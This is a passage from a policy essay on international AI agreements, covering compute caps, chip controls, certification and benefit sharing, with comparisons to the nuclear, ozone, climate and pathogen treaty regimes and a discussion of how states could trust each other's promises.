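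Countries that joined MAGIC would ban large training runs outside its laboratory, have cloud companies enforce the ban, and withhold advanced chips from countries that stayed out. They would share in the benefits of the laboratory's work, which might begin with medical discoveries. But most of them would have no access to its internal research, and the laboratory would vet results before sharing them, even with members. In Justen's terms, MAGIC would share a lot of benefits but much less power. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether the ban is politically feasible.

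The other proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is a draft treaty that would require all parties to prohibit the development, possession and use of models trained with more than 10^24 computing operations, whether civilian or military. The leading states therefore couldn't keep any such models they already had. The parties would report where their large collections of chips were and negotiate over inspections. A yearly conference would review the cap, and an agency could later change or lift it.

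MAGIC's suggested threshold is also 10^24 operations, which is very low by today's standards. According to Belfield, OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, twenty times the threshold. If an advanced chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a thousand of them would reach the cap in about a month. At $2 an hour per chip, this would cost roughly $1.4 million. Many companies in India or Brazil could afford that, so the ban would restrict far more countries than the two that lead.

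Miotti's treaty would also require regulation of models trained with more than 10^21 operations, a thousandth of the cap. On the same assumptions, a university in Sorana could reach that level with $1,400 of computing time. It would then have to show that it followed safeguards, which might include risk assessments and outside audits. Both thresholds would fall over time as developers learned to do more with less compute.

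Sorana would also lose access to most of today's leading chatbots under the treaty, because their developers used more compute than the cap allows. In return, every party would promise to work in good faith towards distributing the benefits of safe AI globally. This promise is one sentence long and includes no funding or deadline. Sorana should therefore join only if it thinks the lower risk of catastrophe is worth the loss by itself.

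Scholefield and colleagues propose a middle position, a conditional treaty that would let developers continue work above a compute threshold under strict oversight, but would allow a network of national AI safety institutes to pause it if the risks were unacceptable. Belfield also proposes a joint project, in which the United States, allied democracies and private companies would train frontier models together. None of the allies he names is a developing country, and he considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable, whereas China could help to lead MAGIC.

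The table compares the main designs. The Oxford framework is a set of mechanisms rather than a single treaty, so several of its entries would depend on which mechanisms governments chose.

| Design | Frontier AI states give | Developing countries give | Who checks | What happens to outsiders | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips for Peace | Regulation of their own companies; contributions to benefit sharing | The same regulation; export controls | International inspectors, other members and powerful states | They lose frontier chips and high-risk models | Members set standards; recipients help to design benefits |
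| Secure Chips Agreement | Regulation of their own companies; chips for compliant countries | Regulation to the agency's standards; chip tracking | An international agency and a chip registry | They cannot buy advanced chips in large quantities | The agency on standards; chip producers on sales |
| Certification of jurisdictions | Regulation of civilian AI; market access | The same regulation; bans on uncertified imports | An organisation that reviews each country's oversight | They lose export markets and perhaps chips | A board with frontier and other states, experts and civil society |
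| Oxford framework | Money, technology and training | Readiness; help with non-proliferation | Depends on the mechanism | Depends on the mechanism | Depends on the mechanism |
| MAGIC | An end to advanced training outside one laboratory | The same ban | Cloud companies and other members | They lose chips and the equipment to make them | Members jointly, with few taking part in the research |
| Compute-cap treaty | An end to all models above the cap | The same ban; regulation of much smaller models | Governments report; inspections need further talks | No trade penalty | A yearly conference, later an agency |

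### Do the obligations run both ways?

The safety rules would usually burden frontier AI states more than developing countries. A promise to test frontier models before release could delay an American company's product by months, but Sorana would lose nothing by making the same promise, because nobody there can afford to train such models. The criticism that these agreements mainly restrain countries that could not build frontier AI anyway fits the chip controls better than the safety rules. Under the Secure Chips Agreement, the countries that make the chips would decide whether other countries had regulated well enough to buy them.

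Chips for Peace, the Secure Chips Agreement and certification would all let a company that met the standards in testing go on to build a more powerful model. If the standards were weak, the rules would hardly slow anyone down. Only MAGIC and the compute cap would end the frontier AI states' own frontier programmes from the outset.

Trager and colleagues leave a large gap by excluding AI systems that states build for their armed forces or intelligence services. They expect progress on military AI to be slower and the serious risks to appear first in civilian AI, and they hope that civilian rules will serve as a trial for military ones. O'Keefe doubts that governments would regulate their own projects as strictly as they regulate private companies. If they didn't, the American government could order a military version of a model that was too dangerous for civilian release. Pakistan, which has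 called for limits on military AI, would get little protection from an agreement that excluded it. Miotti's treaty would cover both civilian and military AI, but that would make it much harder for the United States or China to sign.

Some supporters of benefit sharing intend it to preserve the leader's advantage. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could share benefits to secure its lead, which would allow more safety work because a leader with no close rival can move more slowly. But the leader could also use its advantage to race ahead, so countries that help protect the lead should ask it to commit to spending the extra time on safety.

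The duty to share benefits is much weaker than the safety rules. Miotti's treaty sets exact numerical thresholds but doesn't specify the amount of benefits, and O'Keefe's contributors would have to give an unspecified amount. If the United States gave $10 billion in the first year and $1 billion in the second, Sorana might feel cheated, but it would be hard to show that the United States had broken the agreement.

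The United States could also penalise Sorana more easily than Sorana could penalise the United States. If Sorana stopped inspecting its data centres, the United States and its allies could withhold chips. If the United States stopped paying, Sorana could leave, but it would then lose whatever access it still had. The Netherlands and Taiwan could put real pressure on the United States because American companies need Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. But both rely on American military protection and might not want to risk it over payments to Sorana.

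Certification gives developing countries a better way to respond, because a country that imports AI can close its market to uncertified suppliers. Sorana's market is too small to matter much, but if India and fifty other countries refused AI products from an uncertified United States, American companies would notice the lost sales. Hospitals and businesses in the importing countries would suffer too, so the threat would be most credible if a certified supplier elsewhere could replace the American products.

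An organisation might still hesitate to take away the certificate of its most powerful member. The Financial Action Task Force, which Trager and colleagues use as a model, publishes lists of countries with weak rules against money laundering. Its 2016 review found serious gaps in American rules for identifying who owns companies, but the task force has never listed the United States, though it has listed many developing countries. Trager and colleagues want a board with members from both frontier and other states, which could help if the other states had enough votes. The board could also make a frontier AI state's certificate depend on paying its share of the benefits, so that a state that didn't pay would risk losing markets.

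## What do earlier bargains over nuclear energy, ozone, climate and pathogens show?

The ozone treaty gave both rich and poor countries most of what they wanted. The nuclear treaty has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states low, but many of its members think the nuclear powers haven't kept their side of the bargain. Rich countries met their main climate pledge two years late, and governments have yet to finish the rules for exchanging pathogens and vaccines.

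Several AI proposals borrow from these cases, such as Belfield's chip agreement, which is modelled on the nuclear bargain. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of such proposals, warns that analogies with decades-old organisations often understate how much global politics has changed. Governments now tend to extend existing bodies or make non-binding agreements instead of founding new institutions. A bargain like the 1987 ozone agreement might therefore be hard to repeat, even if AI posed a similar problem.

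### Nuclear energy

In December 1953, US President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that countries share nuclear technology for peaceful purposes through an international agency. His proposal, Atoms for Peace, led to the creation of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957, and the United States also supplied research reactors and training directly. Recipients promised to use this help peacefully, but they didn't have to renounce nuclear weapons.

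India broke its promise of peaceful use, at least as its suppliers understood it. Canada had supplied a research reactor, and the United States the heavy water to run it. In 1974 India exploded a device containing plutonium from that reactor and called it a peaceful nuclear explosion.

Scholars disagree about how typical India was. Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme. Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Miller suggests that these programmes attract scrutiny and give a country more to lose from sanctions. Both could be right, since help can teach scientists what a weapons programme needs while making their government more vulnerable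 to sanctions.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 required much more of recipients. UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. These are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members renounce nuclear weapons and must accept IAEA inspections of their nuclear material, which the five are not required to do. A member can leave with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

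Pandey (2026), in *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right'*, identifies two rewards for the states that renounced nuclear weapons. The first is cooperation on civilian nuclear energy. Article IV of the NPT gives every member a right to peaceful nuclear technology and obliges members that are able to help others to do so, with particular attention to developing areas. The second is the security that disarmament would bring. Article VI obliges all members to negotiate on disarmament in good faith.

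The treaty has 191 members, and its record on weapons is better than many people expected. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The treaty is only part of the reason so few countries have nuclear weapons, because many members never wanted them or relied on an ally's. Inspectors missed a secret nuclear programme in Iraq, a member, until after the 1991 Gulf War, because they had mostly checked the sites that Iraq declared.

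Developing countries have received peaceful nuclear technology, but on a small scale. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Report for 2024* (2025) puts the agency's technical cooperation funding at €135.4 million in 2024 and €1.114 billion over the ten years to 2024. The 2024 sum is about two cents for each person in the developing world. The largest areas of spending in 2025 were health, food, farming and safety, according to the EU (2026). Global Issues' *IAEA chief urges countries to recommit to nuclear non-proliferation* (2025) reports that one programme has built hospitals, bought radiotherapy machines or trained physicists in 40 countries. This help may be very valuable to cancer patients there, but it falls far short of a national nuclear industry.

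Donors have mostly paid what they were supposed to. Payments into the agency's main cooperation fund reached at least 92% of the target in every year from 2015 to 2024. Fifty of the agency's 177 members paid nothing in 2024, but most of them owed very little, and the United States and China each paid almost 99% of their shares. The weakness is the target itself, which was only €96 million. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, wants a higher target because some approved projects have no funding.

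The Non-Aligned Movement complains more about restrictions than about money. Its *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) objects that exclusive groups of suppliers limit exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes. Suppliers formed the best-known of these groups after India's 1974 nuclear test. In 2008 that group exempted India from its rules, so India could buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. The IAEA also helps countries outside the treaty, including Pakistan. Members that renounced weapons can therefore reasonably question what they gained by joining.

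In *Safeguards* (2025), the Non-Aligned Movement asks the nuclear powers to accept full inspections themselves and to stop restricting exports to states that already do. Indonesia could make a similar complaint about the American chip rules.

Disarmament is the larger grievance. The nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, 90% of them American or Russian, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The total was about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but most of the cuts came from deals between Washington and Moscow around the end of the Cold War. The last treaty limiting those two countries' arsenals expired in February 2026, and some nuclear states are building more weapons. Close American allies are also dissatisfied. In a paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Japan and eleven other non-nuclear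 states call progress inadequate, particularly on disarmament.

Members also never settled what Article IV covers. A power station usually needs uranium enriched to 3–5% and a bomb needs about 90%, but the same machines can produce both. Pandey points out that the treaty neither grants nor forbids a right to enrich. The United States holds that the right to peaceful nuclear energy has conditions, while Russia maintained in *Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov* that the treaty puts no limit on enrichment levels. By 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, and the IAEA had found it in breach of its obligations. The United States and Israel bombed Iran in February 2026, within two days of Oman reporting significant progress in talks between the United States and Iran. Pandey considers this a dangerous precedent that may push Iran to leave the treaty.

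NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty, and in May 2026 they failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) attributes the deadlock to Iran, while *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (Jiji Press, 2026) attributes it to differences over disarmament. Negotiators had already weakened the text on both subjects. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses. The treaty remains in force without a final document, but repeated failure makes it harder to ask members for new commitments, such as more thorough inspections.

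An AI agreement could repeat the dispute over enrichment if it promised access to "peaceful AI" without specifying whether this includes training one's own models. India would assume that it does. A promise can also be too specific. Article V of the NPT offers non-nuclear states cheap nuclear explosions for peaceful projects. Digging canals was once considered as a use for these explosions, but nobody wants them now. A promise of access to a particular generation of AI model would become worthless much faster.

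The comparison with AI fails because nuclear inspectors can physically distinguish fuel for a power station from material for a bomb. They can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. A capable AI model may help with both vaccines and pathogens, and a thief can copy it without removing anything. Dennis and colleagues note that software spreads more easily than physical technology. Also, most NPT members gave up a weapon they had no plans to build, whereas a country that gave up the most capable AI could lose economic growth as well as military strength.

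### Ozone

In the 1980s, refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans contained chemicals called CFCs, which destroy the ozone layer that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Rich countries used most of them, but growing industries in China and India could have cancelled out any cuts they made. In return for poor countries giving up CFCs, rich countries offered them more time to do so in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and later added money.

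Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg of the main chemicals per person got ten extra years to comply. In the end, rich countries had to stop producing and using CFCs for most purposes by 1996, and developing countries by 2010. In 1990 members agreed to set up a Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra cost of complying. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee, so neither group can decide alone how to spend the money.

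The Protocol also barred members from trading CFCs with countries that stayed out, and later from importing products from those countries that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators. Both the trade limits and the promised payments contributed to India's decision to join in 1992. China had joined a year earlier, after members agreed to create the Fund.

These measures worked much better together than any of them would have alone. Suppose a refrigerator factory in a developing country needs $2 million of new equipment to stop using CFCs. With only a longer deadline, it would still have to pay the $2 million. With only the Fund, it could convert for free, but a competitor in a country outside the treaty might undercut it by using the cheaper CFCs. With only the trade limits, it would have to pay for the equipment or lose its exports, and its government could fairly say that rich countries had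 forced the treaty on it.

With all three, the Fund pays the $2 million, the factory can wait until its old machines wear out and the new chemicals are cheaper, and the trade limits keep the competitor's refrigerators out of members' markets. Rich countries could also carry out the threat, since they lost little by refusing to trade with a few outsiders. As more countries joined, staying out became more expensive and there were fewer outsiders to punish.

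Developing countries had some protection if the money didn't come. Under the amended Article 5, their ability to meet the limits depends on effective financial cooperation and technology transfer. A country that has done everything practicable but can't comply because this help is inadequate can notify the other members. They must then decide what to do, and can't start the usual breach procedure against that country in the meantime. None of the AI proposals described earlier has a clause as specific as this.

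Every UN member state has ratified the Montreal Protocol. Members have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances it controls, and the Multilateral Fund has spent more than $4 billion since 1991. In a 2022 assessment, scientists expected ozone over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by about 2040, and over Antarctica by about 2066.

There was some cheating on the CFC ban. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. The scientists detected the rise by sampling the air, so they didn't need a company or government to admit to it.

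The comparison with AI fails because CFCs could be replaced without losing what customers wanted. A substitute that kept food cold at a similar price was good enough for refrigerator owners, and the companies that made CFCs could also sell the substitutes. With AI, the capability that makes a model dangerous is often the one customers pay for. For example, a model that is worse at finding software flaws is safer but less useful to the people who repair those flaws.

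### Climate

The climate bargain gives rich countries heavier duties because they caused more of the warming and can pay more. Under the UN climate convention of 1992, they were to cut emissions first and help developing countries with money and technology. In return, developing countries would take part and gradually limit their own emissions.

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave binding targets only to rich countries and former communist ones. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that would bind rich countries without giving developing countries commitments, and the United States never ratified the Protocol. China had no binding target even after its emissions overtook America's in the mid-2000s, because the Protocol assigned duties using a list of countries from 1992. The Paris Agreement of 2015 abandoned this approach and lets every member set its own target, with no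 penalty for missing it.

A fixed list would cause similar trouble in AI. If an agreement gave frontier duties only to the United States and China, a company in India or the UAE could reach the frontier without its country having any. Giving duties to any country that hosts models above a capability threshold would avoid this, though governments would then argue about where to set that threshold.

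At the Copenhagen summit in 2009, rich countries promised to mobilise $100 billion a year for developing countries by 2020. They reached the target in 2022, according to the OECD.

| Year | Climate finance counted by the OECD | Difference from the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $83.3 billion | −$16.7 billion |
| 2021 | $89.6 billion | −$10.4 billion |
| 2022 | $115.9 billion | +$15.9 billion |

Over these three years donors delivered $288.8 billion by their own accounting, or 96% of the $300 billion pledged. That is a better record than you might expect from the political argument about it. But the pledge didn't define exactly what counted. Most of the public money in 2022 was loans, which the OECD counts at face value even though the recipient has to pay them back. Oxfam estimated the true value of that year's support at $28–35 billion.

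The pledge also didn't set how much each country should contribute. If a group of 20 countries promises $100 billion and delivers $83 billion, each can say that the others should have paid more. The IAEA and the Multilateral Fund partly avoid this problem by calculating what each donor owes. Frontier AI states that want developing countries to believe a promise of benefits should therefore state the amount, what counts towards it and who pays which part.

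Late delivery gave developing countries a reason to doubt the next promise. At the 2024 summit in Baku, rich countries agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035, and India's negotiator called the deal "an optical illusion". It is hard to tell how much of this anger came from the missed deadline, since developing countries had also asked for far more money. Still, the delay does not seem to have been worth it for the donors. The combined shortfall in 2020 and 2021 was $27.1 billion, a small sum for economies that produce more than $50 trillion a year, and developing countries have criticized them for it ever since.

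Solar power may have done more for the climate bargain than the pledge did. The cost of electricity from large solar farms fell by about 90% between 2010 and 2023, so governments could choose cleaner energy because it was cheaper.

Climate is a poor model for AI in two respects. First, almost every country emits greenhouse gases, so climate negotiators need the cooperation of dozens of governments. Only a few countries host frontier AI companies, so an agreement between those few could achieve much more on safety than a similar agreement could on emissions. Second, a grant for a solar farm both helps the recipient and reduces emissions, but a grant for AI chips doesn't make anyone safer unless it also pays for tests or security.

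### Pathogens

Developing countries had more bargaining power over pathogens than they usually have. For decades, laboratories around the world had sent influenza samples to a network run by the World Health Organization (WHO), and companies used them to make vaccines. In 2007 Indonesia, which had many human cases of the deadly H5N1 bird flu, stopped sending its samples. It had learned that an Australian company had used an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine that Indonesians might not be able to get or afford in a pandemic.

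Indonesia took a risk, since a delay in spotting a dangerous mutation could have led to deaths anywhere, including in Indonesia. But it got the attention of governments that had ignored the problem. After four years of negotiation, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011.

Under the Framework, countries share samples of influenza viruses that could cause a pandemic. A vaccine maker that wants them signs a contract with the WHO in advance. It might promise to donate 10% of its vaccine production in a pandemic or to reserve doses at affordable prices. The WHO estimates that the contracts would give it more than 400 million doses. Companies that use the network also together pay about $28 million a year, roughly half of what the network cost to run when the Framework began.

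Nobody knows whether the companies would deliver, because there has not been an influenza pandemic since 2009. The vaccine makers' home governments might stop exports if their own citizens wanted the doses. The Framework also covers physical samples much better than genetic sequences. A laboratory can now make a vaccine from a downloaded sequence without receiving the virus or signing the contract.

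The WHO's Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework didn't cover Covid-19, because it applies only to influenza. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, which helped companies develop vaccines quickly, and rich countries then bought most of the early doses. In November 2021 South African scientists quickly reported the Omicron variant, and many countries responded by banning travellers from southern Africa. Neither experience encouraged developing countries to share information about pathogens before negotiating what they would get in return.

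WHO members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but they left the exchange of pathogens and vaccines to an annex. In principle, participating vaccine makers would make 20% of their production available to the WHO in a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. This would be a useful guarantee but well below an equal share, since about half the world's people live in low- and lower-middle-income countries. The remaining dispute is about when companies have to accept their obligations (KBIA, *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'*, 2026).

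Many developing countries want companies to sign a contract before seeing the pathogen data. Rich countries argue that this would slow research when speed matters most, because scientists need to combine the data freely with other data. James Love, director of the non-profit Knowledge Ecology International, has proposed a compromise in which everybody could use the data, but a company would have to sign a contract if it wanted to sell the resulting product in a member country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network objects that developing countries would lose their leverage, since a company could refuse to sign years later.

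Her objection is strongest when members buy little of the product. If a company can sell every dose in the United States, which has left the WHO, a threat to bar it from Malawi won't persuade it to sign. If the members include the EU, India and Brazil, the company has more reason to do so. Developing countries that own training data for AI face the same choice. They can ask developers to pay before using the data, or they can make payment a condition of selling the model in their markets. The second option depends on the size of those markets, but it still works after someone has copied the data.

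The annex is unfinished in late 2026. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) reports that negotiators met again in November and now aim for adoption in May 2027. Countries can't begin to ratify the Pandemic Agreement until the annex is adopted, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system*, and 60 must ratify it before it takes effect.

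Meanwhile, the United States is making its own deals to exchange health aid for pathogen data. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute, speaking to NPR, compared these deals to termites in the wood of a house that others are trying to build. A single country may be wiser to accept aid now than to wait for a system that may never exist. But each deal gives the United States another source of data and leaves the remaining countries with less to bargain with. Separate AI deals with India or Malaysia could similarly weaken developing countries that want to negotiate together.

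Few developing countries have anything that frontier AI companies need as urgently as vaccine makers needed Indonesia's viruses. Nobody can make a vaccine against a new strain until someone shares the virus or its sequence, but an AI developer that can't get recordings of Yoruba can still release a slightly worse chatbot in most of the world.

### The conditions for success, and whether AI meets them

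The ozone bargain had five advantages that the others had only in part: something measurable to restrict, a cheap substitute, money for compliance costs, a penalty for staying out, and something poorer countries could withhold. Four cases are too few to show which of these mattered most. The ozone problem was also smaller, since CFCs made up much less of the economy than fossil fuels do or AI may.

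| Condition | Nuclear | Ozone | Climate | Pathogens | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable item | Yes, nuclear material | Yes, a list of chemicals | Mostly | Samples yes, sequences hardly | Chips and large training runs, but not copies of models |
| Cheap substitute | Partly, other energy and allies' protection | Yes | Increasingly, solar and wind | No | For many everyday uses |
| Funded compliance costs | Partly | Yes | Partly, and late | Partly | Hardly at all so far |
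| Penalty for staying out | Weak, especially for India since 2008 | Yes, lost trade | No | Only for influenza companies that need samples | Possible, through chips or markets |
| Something to withhold | Yes, for states able to build weapons | Yes, future CFC production | Yes, future emissions | Yes, samples and data | Some, but little for the poorest |

**Measurement.** Governments can count advanced chips and estimate how much compute a training run uses. But developers learn to do more with less compute, so any fixed threshold becomes outdated. The Montreal Protocol shows how limits could be updated. Its members can tighten limits on chemicals already listed by a vote that binds everyone, without each parliament having to ratify a new treaty. The vote needs majorities of both developing countries and other countries. Air samples can reveal emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals, but AI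 has no equivalent test, so an agreement would rely much more on access to data centres and on what companies report.

Frontier AI states would find strict limits harder to accept than most developing countries would, the reverse of the usual worry about poor countries joining treaties. Poor countries have better substitutes for frontier AI than frontier companies do. If nobody trains a stronger model next year, a Ghanaian school that uses a mathematics tutor on basic phones loses little, while a company that has spent billions of dollars on that model loses a great deal. CFC makers had replacement chemicals to sell, but the company has nothing comparable.

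**Compliance costs** look affordable, at least for basic regulation. If each of roughly 130 developing countries needed $5 million a year for a regulator with trained staff, the total would be $650 million. The Multilateral Fund's budget for 2024 to 2026 is $965 million, or about $322 million a year, so an AI fund would need about twice as much. The money would also pay for the capacity-building that governments put first in the UN consultations. It would not compensate a country for turning away Chinese data-centre customers, which could cost far more. An AI fund would also have to pay regulators' salaries every year, whereas the Multilateral Fund pays to convert a refrigerator factory only once.

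Penalties on outsiders work if an agreement's members control nearly all the supply. An AI agreement could therefore put much more pressure on outsiders if China joined, since Chinese open-weight models now soften the loss of American chips. A ban on goods made with uncertified AI, as Trager and colleagues propose, may be impractical. Members of the Montreal Protocol considered banning goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as electronics cleaned with them, and decided in 1993 that this wasn't feasible. Customs officers would find it even harder to tell which AI was used to design a product.

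China and India got a better ozone deal because they could have produced large amounts of CFCs. Indonesia got a better influenza deal because it had samples of the virus. Most developing countries have less leverage over AI, and frontier AI states can often do without any one of them.

Evidence of new AI-enabled attacks may give developing countries something closer to Indonesia's samples to bargain with. If criminals first use a new method against a bank in Dhaka, the bank's records could help developers and other banks stop it. Bangladesh could offer to share such records quickly in return for early fixes and access to defensive tools. The bank's records would be most useful when the attackers use an open-weight model, because a developer that runs the model on its own machines may already have records of the attack. The deal would also need a promise that countries won't lose business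 for reporting attacks, as southern Africa did after reporting Omicron.

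## Why would either side trust the other to keep its promise?

Each side in an exchange of access for safety commitments has to act before it knows whether the other will keep its word. A developing country might turn away Chinese data-centre customers and rebuild its tax office around an American model, then lose access to the model a year later. A frontier AI state might supply chips or models that end up with a rival army or a criminal gang. Developing countries have some reason to be wary, since rich countries delivered climate money late and the nuclear powers kept their weapons. In the numerical example above, a country should refuse to join if it thinks its chance of getting the promised access is below 60%.

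Providers prefer revocable access because it lets them cut off a criminal customer or a government that stops inspecting its data centres. But the recipient can't be sure the provider will use this power only against bad behaviour. *Sharing the AI Windfall* therefore concludes that a promise of revocable benefits must be more credible than a promise of cash, which is hard to take back once paid.

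### Two cases of withdrawn services

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, and objected that other public models could find the same minor software flaws. It disabled both models for everyone rather than sort its customers by nationality. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

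The Commerce Department first let some "trusted" American organisations use Mythos again, then lifted the controls on 30 June, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. By then Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on future releases and tell it about malicious activity, The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. There is no sign that foreign governments or customers took part in these talks.

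The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models kept working, so many customers could presumably switch to an older one. But it showed that paying customers have little protection. Schoemaker's *The Off-Switch Problem* describes farm advice services and citizen helplines whose developers were building on the models on Friday and had lost access by Saturday. He thinks efforts to spread AI in developing countries have concentrated on price and infrastructure and overlooked this risk.

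A year earlier, Microsoft suspended services to the Indian oil refiner Nayara Energy because of sanctions that neither India nor the United States had imposed. The EU had sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025, mainly because the Russian company Rosneft owns 49% of it. Nayara complained that it couldn't properly reach its own data, according to S&P Global. Nayara has about 8% of India's refining capacity, so a long interruption could have affected the whole country. Shipowners also wanted to end their contracts with Nayara, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025).

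Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services two days after the court issued notice, before the hearing (WorldECR (2025)). The court case probably helped, though Microsoft didn't explain its decision. Microsoft does a lot of business in India, which gives an Indian court more influence over it than a court in Malawi would have. No foreign court could have made Anthropic disobey the American government.

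### What the provider cannot take back

A provider that ships chips abroad may not find out where they end up until it is too late. Several American agencies wanted to list the company Megaspeed as a suspected smuggler of American technology to China, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports*. In November 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell asked why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified May warning about the company. If the suspicions are right, even a provider that receives a warning may let diversion continue for months.

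Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing its weights, by training their own weaker model on its answers, which is called distillation. According to Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, Anthropic claimed in September 2026 that it had disrupted such attempts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot denies that distillation explains the improvements in its Kimi K3 model. Closing an account prevents further copying, but the copier keeps the answers it has already collected, so API access is less revocable than it looks.

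Few developing countries have a company that could make much use of distillation, but a reseller in one of them could pass access to a company that would. On 20 November 2026, OpenAI began screening services that resell direct access to its models, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026). The screening makes sense for OpenAI, but an honest reseller in Jakarta now needs OpenAI's approval to stay in business.

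### Would a decisive lead make promises worthless?

A promise is likely to last while breaking it costs more than keeping it. Suppose sharing AI costs the United States $10 billion a year, and other countries could cost it $30 billion a year by closing their markets if it stopped. The United States then has good reason to keep sharing. But suppose advanced AI later lets it replace most imports and defend itself against any attack, so that retaliation would cost it only $2 billion a year. It would then come out ahead by breaking its promise. Justen worries that other governments will expect this and refuse deals today that would benefit both sides. They may refuse even if they are wrong about what AI will make possible.

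Signing commitments early, while others can still punish a breach, doesn't help by itself, because a promise made in 2027 is as easy to break in 2035 as one made in 2034. Early delivery helps more, if the provider can't take back what it delivers. For example, if donors put $25 billion into a fund that earns 4% a year after inflation, the fund can pay out $1 billion a year indefinitely, whatever the donors later decide. But the donors would lose their leverage once they paid, so they might prefer to pay in instalments as recipients carry out their own commitments.

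No state has a decisive lead over its main rival today, since the best Chinese models are close behind the best American ones. But the United States can already break a promise to Malawi or Laos without fear of punishment, so we can look at its record with such countries, which is mixed. In 2024 it paid almost its full share of the nuclear agency's cooperation fund. In 2025, after a change of government, it closed USAID, its main aid agency, and cancelled most of the agency's programmes. A change of government can evidently end a promise as easily as a change in the balance of power.

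A country with a decisive lead would also be very rich, which would make promises of money easier to keep. If AI doubled American income, $10 billion a year in aid would be half as large a share of it. But promises that limit the leader's own power would become harder to keep. If the United States gave India a vote on whether American companies could release their next model, it would have more to lose by honouring that vote as its lead grew. So the argument is more worrying for power sharing and limits on the leader's own AI than for aid to clinics.

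### Remedies, and which side they reassure

**Phased steps** reassure both sides by limiting what either can lose at once. Sorana, the invented country from the discussion of treaties, could begin by registering its data centres' largest customers in return for a year of cloud time. If that went well, it could turn away Chinese customers in return for a longer subsidy. If the two sides divide an exchange into ten equal steps, a side that cheats gains only about a tenth of the total before the other stops. Phasing works badly if both sides know which step is the last, because at that step neither has a future exchange to lose. A yearly exchange with no end date avoids this problem. Some transfers, such as handing over a model's weights, can't be divided into steps.

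Treaties mainly reassure the recipient, since a new president can end a subsidy that depends on a predecessor's order. But American presidents have left treaties without asking the Senate, and treaties usually let members put national security first. A long notice period may be more useful to Sorana than a formal promise. If the United States had to give two years' notice before ending access, Sorana would have time to move its tax office to another model.

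**Assets in escrow** are held by a neutral party, and a side that breaks the agreement loses its deposit. Justen calls this idea speculative. Suppose access for Sorana costs the United States $100 million a year under a five-year agreement. After the first year, the United States could save $400 million by stopping. A deposit of more than $400 million, which would go to Sorana if the United States stopped, would remove that incentive. The deposit would have to be held outside the United States so that the US government couldn't freeze it. Sorana can't afford a similar deposit, so the United States would have to rely on withholding future benefits if Sorana broke the agreement.

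A provider could also put a copy of the model in escrow, as software companies sometimes do with their source code. The neutral party would release it to Sorana if the provider ended the service for a reason the agreement didn't allow. This would reassure Sorana more than money would, if it had computers to run the model. But the provider would worry that someone might steal the copy.

**Outside inspection** usually reassures the provider, because inspectors visit the recipient's data centres. It could also reassure the recipient if inspectors checked what the provider delivered, including how often the service was down and why the provider refused particular customers. Inspectors can show that either side broke its promise, but someone else has to act on the breach.

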